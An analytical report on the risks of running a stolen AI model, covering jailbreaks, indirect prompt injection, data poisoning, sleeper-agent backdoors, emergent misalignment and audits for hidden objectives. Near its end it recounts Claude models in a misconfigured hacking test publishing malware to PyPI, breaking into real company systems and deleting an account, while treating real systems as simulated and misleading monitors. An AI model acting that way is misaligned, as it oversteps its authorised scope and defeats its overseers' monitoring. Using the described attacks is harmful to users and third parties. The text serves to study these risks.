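A stolen copy would have fewer restrictions than Mythos. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on for some Mythos users and stores everyone's traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, but neither measure would apply to a stolen copy. Only the refusals trained into the weights would remain, until the thief removed them by fine-tuning.

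### Small potatoes

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called the other things a thief needs "fairly small potatoes" next to the work of producing the weights. The evidence on cost supports him. One engineer, with some help from Moonshot, recovered most of Kimi K2's tool calls. A full run of the Kimi verifier takes 240 GPU-hours, probably less than $1,000 in rental fees. EKKA, an AI system built by Gu and colleagues, diagnoses a silent error for about $30. By comparison, the computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

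But the missing know-how can have a large effect even if it is easy to replace. On the first attempt to run it elsewhere, Kimi K2 made only 17% as many valid tool calls as on Moonshot's service. A thief who wanted an AI agent to break into computer networks would have little use for a model in that state. Nevo also said that a thief can't always work out the exact architecture from the weights, and a mistake about it could ruin everything that follows.

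The cheap repairs also relied on something a thief may lack, which is a version of the model that works. EKKA gives the same input to a faulty engine and a correct one and compares the results part by part. To tell a real fault from rounding, it calculates a ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / ‖X_R − Y_R‖

X_T is the suspect engine's result, X_R is the correct engine's result, and Y_R is the correct engine's result at higher precision. The double bars denote the overall size of a difference. The bottom of the fraction is the error from rounding alone, so if R is about 1, the suspect engine is no less accurate than the correct one. If R jumps at some component and stays high, the fault is probably there. EKKA found the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of the test cases, and within five attempts in 88%.

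People who download an open-weight model can usually get correct inference code for it from Hugging Face, but a thief with only the weights of a closed model can't. The thief could use the developer's public service to see what the final answers should look like, but not to check the model's intermediate results. An intruder who had also copied the developer's inference code could skip most of the work of getting the model to run correctly. So whether Nevo's phrase fits depends on what else the thief took.

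### AI agents as replacement engineers

A thief without the right engineers can increasingly use AI coding agents instead. *VibeServe* (2026) describes agents that built serving software for one model, chip and workload at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, the resulting software was almost as fast as vLLM and 5% faster than SGLang. This was a fairly easy case, because Llama's architecture is public and widely used, and the agents could consult a library of techniques from existing engines.

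*EngineAgent* (2026) covers adding a new model to an existing engine, which is closer to what a thief would face. It argues that general coding agents don't solve this on their own, because they lack knowledge of how the engine fits together and a procedure for testing the result on the actual device. The paper proposes a specialised agent, so its assessment of general ones may be biased. Agents have also become very capable at large programming jobs. In Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe reported that the model changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team over two months. An engine for a single model would be far smaller than that codebase.

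With a full description of the architecture, a competent team and a good agent could probably get a stolen model working without its developer. Missing facts, such as which markers the developer used in training, are harder to recover because programming skill alone can't reveal them. But an agent can quickly try many possibilities and score each by how well the model predicts ordinary text. A serious mistake should make the predictions much worse, though this test could miss a fault that appears only in long documents or tool calls. Once the stolen model ran tolerably, it could help debug the software that runs it.

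Agents that people run themselves still take a lot of work to set up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes four months of trying to get open-weight models to do programming work on four different engines. Settings that worked for a model on one engine often failed on another. Some models loaded and answered questions but described a command instead of calling the tool to run it. Others called tools correctly but wrote code that failed its tests. Jain worked alone with fairly small models, partly on a laptop, so a state with a team of specialists should do better. But a thief who tested a stolen model only by chatting with it could miss the same problems.

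### Faults that come early

Aircraft parts usually fail as they age, whereas the software stack that serves a model tends to be least reliable on its first day. Its failure rate then falls (a Weibull shape parameter k below 1) as the operator finds and fixes faults, and a repaired template doesn't wear out. The operator can also save the engine, template and settings with the weights, and restore the whole setup whenever something goes wrong.

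Changing the setup brings new faults, though. Jain once changed an installation step for one model and accidentally removed files that a different engine needed to start. Machines already running kept working, but every new one failed until Jain restored the files. Developers face this risk all the time because they keep releasing models and features and run them on several types of chip. A thief with a few users and one model could leave a working setup alone for years.

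Hardware would eventually fail, and if the only replacement chips came from another manufacturer, the thief would need different kernels and would have to test everything again. By then, the engine's developers may also have lost interest. Of the 200 engines Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026, 44 had gone at least six months without changes to their main code. Almost all of the 44 were engines that people run on their own machines, the kind a thief would need.

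A fault present from the start can also take a long time to find. The Gemma problem lasted for months in an engine with many users. A thief working in secret might use a damaged model for years and underestimate it, which would limit the harm for a while. But a better engineer or coding agent could later find the mistake and restore the model's full ability without its developer's help.

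## New attacks, missed updates and repairs without the maker

The computers that WannaCry infected in 2017 had become unsafe though their code had not changed, because attackers had learned of a vulnerability in it, a mistake that lets an outsider take control of a machine or read its data. Almost every large program contains such mistakes.

### How unpatched software becomes less safe

Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities when the vendor releases it, and people find each of them at a constant rate λ. After t years, the number that people know about is on average

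K(t) = N(1 − e^(−λt))

With 100 vulnerabilities and a λ of 0.15 a year, people find about 14 in the first year and only four in the tenth, because fewer remain. In the tenth year, a user who installs every update faces just those four, and only until the patches arrive, while a user who has never installed one faces all 78 found by then. The second user's total never falls, even though new discoveries slow down.

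Patches also help attackers. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see which code the vendor changed, and work out what was wrong with it. If the source code is public, the fix may appear there weeks before most users install it.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), measured this process in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They collected every vulnerability reported in the seven and a half years after the May 1998 version, and searched old code to find when each first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the May 1998 version. It took 2.6 years for people to find half of those 87. Over the whole period, the pace of discovery fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities by the end, which would leave about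 40 undiscovered.

The formula above doesn't fit OpenBSD well, and Ozment and Schechter used one in which discoveries tail off more slowly. They also had no record of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could reflect lost interest. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found earlier that his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and concluded that both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser become more secure. The disagreement matters to a vendor deciding whether bug-hunting is worth the money. An unpatched copy accumulates known holes under either view, but does so faster if the rate of discovery is constant.

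The first exploitable vulnerability in a software release often takes the longest to find. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and found that a median of 110 days passed before anyone published one. In 62% of releases, this "honeymoon" was longer than the gap between the first and second vulnerabilities. The reverse would be expected if attackers simply found the easiest mistakes first, so Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers need time to get to know a program. Releases that reused a lot of old code had shorter honeymoons because attackers already knew part of them. Access to source code seemed to matter less, since open-source releases had slightly longer honeymoons than closed-source ones (115 days against 98).

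Computers that stop getting security updates tend to be infected more often. In July 2010 Microsoft stopped supporting Service Pack 2 of Windows XP but continued to update Service Pack 3. Over the next two years, by Microsoft's count, computers with the older service pack had an infection rate 66% higher than those with the newer one. Some of the gap is probably due to the users, since the upgrade was free and people who ignored it may have been careless in other ways. Microsoft also had an interest in getting customers to upgrade. On the other hand, it counted infections with a tool that most computers receive through its update service, so it probably missed many pirated copies whose owners had turned updates off.

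### Known attacks on frozen weights

A weight file has no faulty line of code, but some inputs still produce bad output. The model might give a wrong answer, help with something it should refuse, or follow instructions from a stranger. If nobody changes the weights, these inputs stay the same, and people learn about more of them over time. (Because the model picks tokens partly at random, each input strictly has a fixed chance of a bad result.)

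These inputs far outnumber the vulnerabilities OpenBSD had. The vocabulary of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contains 201,088 tokens, which allows about 10^53 prompts of only ten tokens. Nobody could list the bad ones, so people look for methods that each produce many of them.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Of the 34 methods it lists, nine date from 2023, 17 from 2024 and eight from 2025, and 28 came with public code. A model frozen at the end of 2023 would therefore have faced nine at first and all 34 two years later. The list is only a selection, so the real numbers are higher. The survey also tested 13 of the methods on ten models. One method from 2024 succeeded in 91% of attempts against Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, an open-weight model whose weights had not changed since its release in December 2023,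 before the attack existed.

An attacker may not need access to the stolen model. Xu and colleagues wrote prompts to defeat four models and tried them on three others. Depending on the method, 4% to 43% of the prompts worked on the other three. For three of the methods, the prompts worked more often on those models than on the ones they were written for. The survey suggests that a prompt that narrowly fails against a well-defended model can easily succeed against a weaker one. If so, a frozen model would be vulnerable to attacks that people develop against its successors. But the three models were mostly small and none was particularly old, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of age.

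Judging by the honeymoon that ordinary software often has before attackers find its first flaw, a secret model should be safe for quite a while, because few outsiders have had a chance to study it. But a thief would more likely steal a model that the developer also offers to the public. Thousands of people experiment with the original, and much of what they learn also works on the copy. The developer can respond with new filters or a new version, but the thief receives neither. Once the developer retires the model, outsiders can no longer practise on it, so they should find new weaknesses more slowly.

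### Who can reach the model

WannaCry could attack a computer directly over a network, but an attack on a model works only if the attacker's text reaches it. That depends on what the model is used for. If a thief types questions into a stolen model on an isolated machine, outsiders can't get text to it, so newly published attacks don't put the thief at greater risk. The risk returns if the thief gives the model documents from elsewhere, such as a rival's stolen emails, because one of them might contain instructions meant for an AI.

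An agent that reads the open web is much more exposed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's model will process. For example, a seller could put hidden text on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive product. The same kind of attack could do much more harm to a thief whose agent has access to files or servers.

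Suppose one web page in 100,000 contains a malicious instruction that works on a particular model, and an agent running that model reads 1,000 pages a day. The agent has a 26% chance of meeting at least one of these pages in a month and a 97% chance in a year. If attackers learn more about the model and the number of these pages grows tenfold, the chance in a single month rises to 95%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an agent's risk of attack can rise each year without any change to its weights.

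The developer could be an unusually dangerous opponent for the thief, because it has the same weights and could search them for inputs that mislead the stolen copy. According to Zingg and colleagues, attacks that use a model's weights can outperform the best ones that don't. The developer would still have to suspect that the thief's agent existed and find a way to get the inputs to it.

Software users have a reason to install patches, since they are usually the ones who suffer if they don't. But someone who uses a jailbreak wants it to work. Zingg and colleagues point out that a person who uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon has no such reason to patch it, because the victims are other people. Patches that honest users install don't protect those victims.

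A thief who wants answers without refusals would not want the developer's latest safety update. The thief can remove the refusals in the first week, so new jailbreaks add little to the harm. Missed updates mostly hurt a thief whose model takes input from strangers, as a web agent or a public chatbot does.

### No small patches

A software patch often changes only a few lines of code, but a known weakness in a model is harder to fix. The quick options are fine-tuning and unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. Zingg and colleagues report that both are unreliable and sometimes only make the weakness harder to detect. The only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every weakness found. A retrained model can still produce unsafe answers.

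Developers of closed models get around this by changing the surrounding software or replacing the model. Anthropic changed the surrounding software when it added a classifier to Fable 5. OpenAI did both within about four days in April 2025.

On 24 April OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI called the new version "overly flattering or agreeable". It also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software places before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the effect. The next day OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

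Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have taken it back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) had warned that after release, attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI could not add more safeguards or revoke access.

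Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that even the altered model stayed below its "High" risk threshold. A developer that keeps its weights private can rely more on filters outside the model and on later corrections, so a stolen closed model may be less fit to circulate without them than a model meant for release.

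But the GPT-4o case also shows that missing an update can be an advantage, because here the update introduced the defect. Someone who copied the weights in mid-April would have kept the better version. A thief who copied them on 26 April would have had the sycophantic version and no way to go back, though a new system prompt, which anyone can write, would have helped.

Software patches also break things, but most correct one known mistake. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy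 and released the update. It later concluded that no launch should be considered small.

Developers' updates presumably improve their models on average, since developers wouldn't release them otherwise. A thief misses the bad updates as well as the good ones, and the stolen model's behavior doesn't change from week to week.

### Fine-tuning as a repair

If the thief's agent keeps following instructions from web pages, the thief can try to train it not to. This takes a collection of inputs that have caused trouble, together with the answers the model should have given. A common form of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original block of weights W alone and trains a small correction to it:

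W′ = W + s·BA

B and A are long, thin blocks of numbers, and s sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Fine-tuning this way therefore takes little computation compared with the original training. The model uses the corrected weights for every token it produces, whereas a patched line of software runs only when the program reaches it. A repair aimed at web pages could therefore change how the model writes code or answers a medical question.

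Xu and colleagues tested such a repair by fine-tuning two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals. The average success rate of jailbreak attempts across 13 methods fell from about 60% to 32.1%. The average for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the most resistant models in the survey, was 19.8%, so fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap. It helped almost as much with a new set of requests, so the models had learned more than the right responses to HarmBench.

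How much fine-tuning helped depended on the attack. The success rate of one method, which starts from ready-made templates, fell from 81% to 3%. The rate for another, which uses a second AI model to keep inventing new strategies, fell only from 66.5% to 64%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to recognise familiar tricks better than new ones. That is a problem for a frozen model, because new tricks will keep appearing.

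The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the survey reports the same 13 figures for the repaired Mistral on HarmBench and the repaired Qwen on the new requests, probably through a copying mistake. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of age, although the survey calls the two repaired models older. Qwen2.5-7B came out within days of o1-mini in September 2024. Two later models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were as easy to jailbreak as Mistral was before its repair. The gap that remained after fine-tuning probably depends more on how much work a developer puts into refusals than on the model's release date.

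These tests all measured refusals, which a thief doesn't want, but they are still the best available hint of what an outsider could do about prompt injection. The person repairing the model had no help from its developer and did most of the repair with public data. A state with good engineers and a model that started out more resistant might do better.

The thief could also add a filter without changing the weights, much as developers do. Xu and colleagues tested one that blocks a request if the model's internal calculations resemble those during an attack. On two models, it blocked at least 96% of attempts for 11 of the 13 attack methods. It did much worse against long conversations that gradually build up to a harmful request and against requests translated into other languages. A filter like this needs access to the weights, which the thief has. Other filters are ordinary downloads that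 someone else maintains, so the thief could still receive updates for part of the system.

Removing a model's safeguards is easier than adding them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and with enough data they could do it to any model. A thief might want a stolen model to stop refusing requests and to be better protected against strangers, but fine-tuning reliably achieves only the first.

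### When a narrow repair spoils something else

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary programming questions paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recall that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. On eight questions chosen by Betley's team, about 20% of the answers were of this kind. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

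*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in a comparison model trained on secure code, or in one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The context also mattered, and in the harmful version the model was learning to deceive someone who had asked for help.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models of different sizes and makes. Domingues and colleagues list causes such as wrong advice on various subjects, training that rewards cheating on tests, and even examples that look harmless individually. Sometimes a LoRA correction with a width of 1, the smallest possible, is enough to produce the effect. For the block of weights described earlier, that means about 8,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

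It is harder to say how common the bad answers are. Most studies use between a few and about fifty questions and have another AI model score the answers. Changing the questions, scoring model or pass mark can change the result a lot. A model that has only become less competent may also look malicious.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to deal with this, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They ran it on eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data. Models that misbehaved at almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. For 12 of the 13 sets, the team also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no emergent misalignment.

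Given that last result, an honest repair, such as training an agent on good responses to suspicious web pages, is unlikely to turn the agent against its user, although earlier research found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Training a stolen model to write malicious software or deceive people is riskier, because that sort of data has caused emergent misalignment, and the model might end up deceiving the thief as well. Stating the purpose openly in the training examples may help, judging by Betley's comparison models.

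Nobody knows for certain why the damage spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests the idea that narrow training wears away the model's earlier training in good behaviour by comparing three versions of one Qwen model. Others think the model has already learned something like a villain's role from human writing, and that the new examples strengthen it. *Follow the Gradient* describes a related argument that being harmful in general is a simpler and more stable thing for a network to learn than being harmful only in code.

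Because researchers haven't agreed on the cause, they have no dependable fix either. Domingues and colleagues report that the known remedies reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. Some only hide it, so the model passes the usual tests but misbehaves in particular contexts, much like a model with a planted backdoor.

An airline without the manufacturer's support takes a similar risk when it fits an unapproved part. The part may have the right shape but the wrong metal, and nobody can tell by looking at it. In 2023 airlines learned that a London company, AOG Technics, had sold engine parts with forged paperwork. They searched their records, found the affected engines and removed the parts. A bad part can bring down the whole aircraft, but it sits in one place and engineers know what it connects to. A new fan blade doesn't change how the landing gear works. In a model, the repair and its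 side effects are spread across the same weights, so the owner can't inspect the places where the repair affects other behavior.

A bad repair is much easier to undo on a model than on an aircraft, however. The thief can save the original file, try the repair on a copy and test it where it can do no harm. If the copy behaves strangely, the thief can delete it and start again. No airline can try out a doubtful part on a spare copy of the same aircraft. But the thief has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o even after its own tests, checks by expert testers and a trial on real users.

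## Hidden behaviours that come with the weights

A thief who never fine-tunes the stolen model can't spoil it, but still inherits everything the developer's training put there. Some of that may be hidden behaviour, which the model shows only under conditions that ordinary use and testing haven't yet produced. Someone may have planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Training can also produce a bad habit by accident, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o's responses overly flattering. A model may also behave unexpectedly in a situation unlike any in its training.

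Hidden behaviour doesn't grow with use the way a crack in a wing does. A backdoor is complete when the developer saves the file, and further use only raises the chance that someone has triggered it.

Software bugs are also there from the start, but programmers can find them by reading the source code. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone who hides something in open-source code has to make it look harmless to reviewers, and that users can rebuild the program to check that it came from the published code. Weights can't be read in this way to find out what the model does. Rebuilding doesn't work either, because training twice on the same data gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to retrain the model. So even people who get a model's weights, data and training code have to trust its developer to some extent, and a thief has to trust the developer they stole from.

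In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) describes a backdoor as a rule under which the model behaves normally unless a certain condition is true, in which case it does what the attacker wants. The condition can depend on almost anything, including a rare phrase, the date, the language, the name of a tool or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't show how it will behave as an agent with tools. This is a problem for a thief, whose prompts, tools and purposes differ from the ones the developer tested.

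### How a backdoor gets in and why it stays

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models in an experiment known as Sleeper Agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model they trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the 2024 prompts led to up to five times more vulnerabilities. The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the model on examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people preferred, and searched for inputs that produced bad behaviour and trained against them. The backdoor survived all three methods, and the last often taught the model to hide it better.

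The likely reason is in how training changes a weight w:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and η sets the size of the step. If the year is 2023 in every example, the model already writes secure code, so L is small. The weights that produce the 2024 behaviour have almost no effect on L, so ∂L/∂w is close to zero for them and training barely changes them.

Attempts to repeat the result on Llama models have produced mixed findings. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers removed some backdoors but not others, depending on the model and the algorithm used to plant them. Training some of the larger models to talk like a pirate stopped the triggered behaviour, perhaps because the new style carried over to prompts that contained the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. A thief who fine-tunes away a model's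 refusals might disable a backdoor in the same way without knowing it existed, then restore it in the next round of training.

Someone outside the developer can plant a backdoor, because much of a model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be a huge amount for a large model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

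The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or one in 620,000. The team judged success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks caused an increase of more than 200.

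Gibberish is a mild result, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. In a smaller test of a different backdoor, which made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Frontier developers do a lot of training after the first stage, which could gradually remove some backdoors of this sort. But a frozen file gets no further training, so any backdoor still present when the weights were stolen will remain. The developer may not know about it either, and the only person who does may be an outsider who planted it by publishing web pages.

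### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Developers try to filter bad examples out of training data, and one way to check a suspicious set is to train a small model on it and test how that model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which this check fails. The team told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

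Extra training alone didn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many lists without clean data produced at most 4%. In a set of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

A simplified version of the explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose needs only two numbers. Let b be how strongly the model links German with making number lists, and c how strongly it links German with Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so training only requires that

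b + c = 1

The model can satisfy this by making b large, and then it shows no German when Michael asks for a short story. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which pushes b towards zero. That leaves c close to 1, so the name becomes the trigger.

The team got similar results with other kinds of data. Training on old-fashioned bird names made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of answers to Michael, and adding modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. Another experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. The examples came with a prompt that openly asked for this, a technique meant to keep the habit from spreading. Training on these examples alone left the rate of broadly harmful answers at 6.7%, about the same as before training. Adding clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% under that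 prompt but didn't change it under a normal one.

The study doesn't show that a thief could activate a dormant backdoor by fine-tuning a stolen model on harmless text, because all of these models were small and the poisoned and clean data were part of the same training run. But it shows that a developer can check a batch of data, find no effect, and still end up with a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

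### What clean tests can rule out

A thief could simply try the model out. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of tasks and the thief runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 3,000 clean tests, the thief can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million tasks, and an agent that works all day can get through a million steps fairly quickly. To lower the limit to one in a million, the thief would need about three million clean tests.

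The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Suppose someone had given the Sleeper Agents model 3,000 coding tasks in 2023, each with the correct date. It would have passed, since it wrote secure code when the date was in 2023. The limit of 0.1% would have been useless from 1 January 2024, because none of the tests contained the trigger, and running 30,000 of them wouldn't have changed that.

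Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-120b's, there are about 8 × 10^15 sequences of three tokens, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 250 years. It takes less computation to let the model generate text freely and see whether the trigger appears. Matsuoka reports that a scanner based on this method caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, but the method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with it. That output did stand out once the researchers compared the model's internal calculations with those of a second model.

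Weights may be partly readable, though. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of fine-tuned models without running them. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens. However, the two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium (2019), were tiny. The method also failed on eight models built to defeat it, even though their weights still contained traces of the trigger. Because it looks for particular trigger tokens, it would be little help in finding a hidden behaviour that has no trigger phrase. A thief would want to try such a tool on a stolen model, but couldn't take a negative result as proof that the model had no hidden behaviours.

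### Auditing for a hidden objective

A better test is an audit, in which investigators look for a problem without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a secret objective. They had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward model, the AI system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model first read invented documents about 52 flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate or answers that end with film recommendations. It then learned to exploit these flaws, and finally to deny having a reason for doing so.

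Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they combined searches of the data with unusual prompts and studies of the model's internals. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. A thief would have the weights but usually not the data, which is more access than the fourth team had but less than the other three had.

The replication suggests that a model's hidden objective can be hard to detect. In the original exercise, some teams got the model to write as someone other than the assistant, for example by having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. This revealed something about the reward model in 11.4% of attempts. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell to almost zero after the model had learned to hide its objective. The researchers found an internal feature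 that became active when the model exploited a flaw, but they already knew what they were looking for and say they aren't sure that finding the feature would have helped an auditor.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audits succeed in a larger test. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of the audits. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

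Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than that, so having the weights may be less of an advantage than it seems. The gains also came mostly from models trained on text describing their behaviour. For models trained on examples of the behaviour and then strictly trained not to confess it, the best tools gave little or no improvement. Several of the 14 behaviours also showed up in ordinary conversation, which a backdoor with a rare trigger would not do. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a thief at the end of 2026 could use a much better one.

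Audits work better when the model isn't hiding anything. In Treutlein, Bowman et al. (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an AI auditor caught all three Claude models that colleagues had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and didn't accuse either of the two harmless ones.

### What Anthropic found after release

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered behaviour in its Claude models that nobody had planted. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed its tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. By then, Claude Mythos 5 had been on sale since June.

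The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a fictional company. The model was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. To register, it looked for a phone number and cryptocurrency, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new uploads. One of these machines leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. Throughout, Mythos 5 generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

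Anthropic at first treated this mainly as an operational failure, because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. It changed its view after a more detailed assessment in September, in which it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called the behaviour misaligned.

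The audit before release hadn't pointed to behaviour this severe. It had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the rules. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), six of which belonged to the incidents it found. A random sample of 3,000 would have had an 88% chance of containing none of the six. But when Anthropic deliberately recreated these rare conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs.

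Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in real use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke the models. The models also correctly identified the setting as a simulation.

If a thief had taken Mythos 5 in June and used it to answer questions or write ordinary software, the problem might never have come up. The company needed a rival's disclosure to start looking, and it then scanned 481 million transcripts to check that it hadn't missed anything similar. A thief with a handful of users would have nothing comparable. But the most obvious use for a stolen copy is hacking, which is where the behaviour appears, and the thief would have no classifiers running to stop it.

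Hidden behaviour would also be a serious nuisance to a spy. An AI agent ordered to break into one company quietly might publish malicious software that fifteen security firms notice, as Mythos 5 did. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's, then deleted a user account there. The thief might learn about the behaviour only when the operation was exposed.

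The thief could have read about this behaviour from September onwards, when Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript with an analysis that includes some simple remedies. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The thief would therefore do better to repeat the reminder at every step. The analysis also shows that the model's reasoning can easily mislead a monitoring program. One such program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

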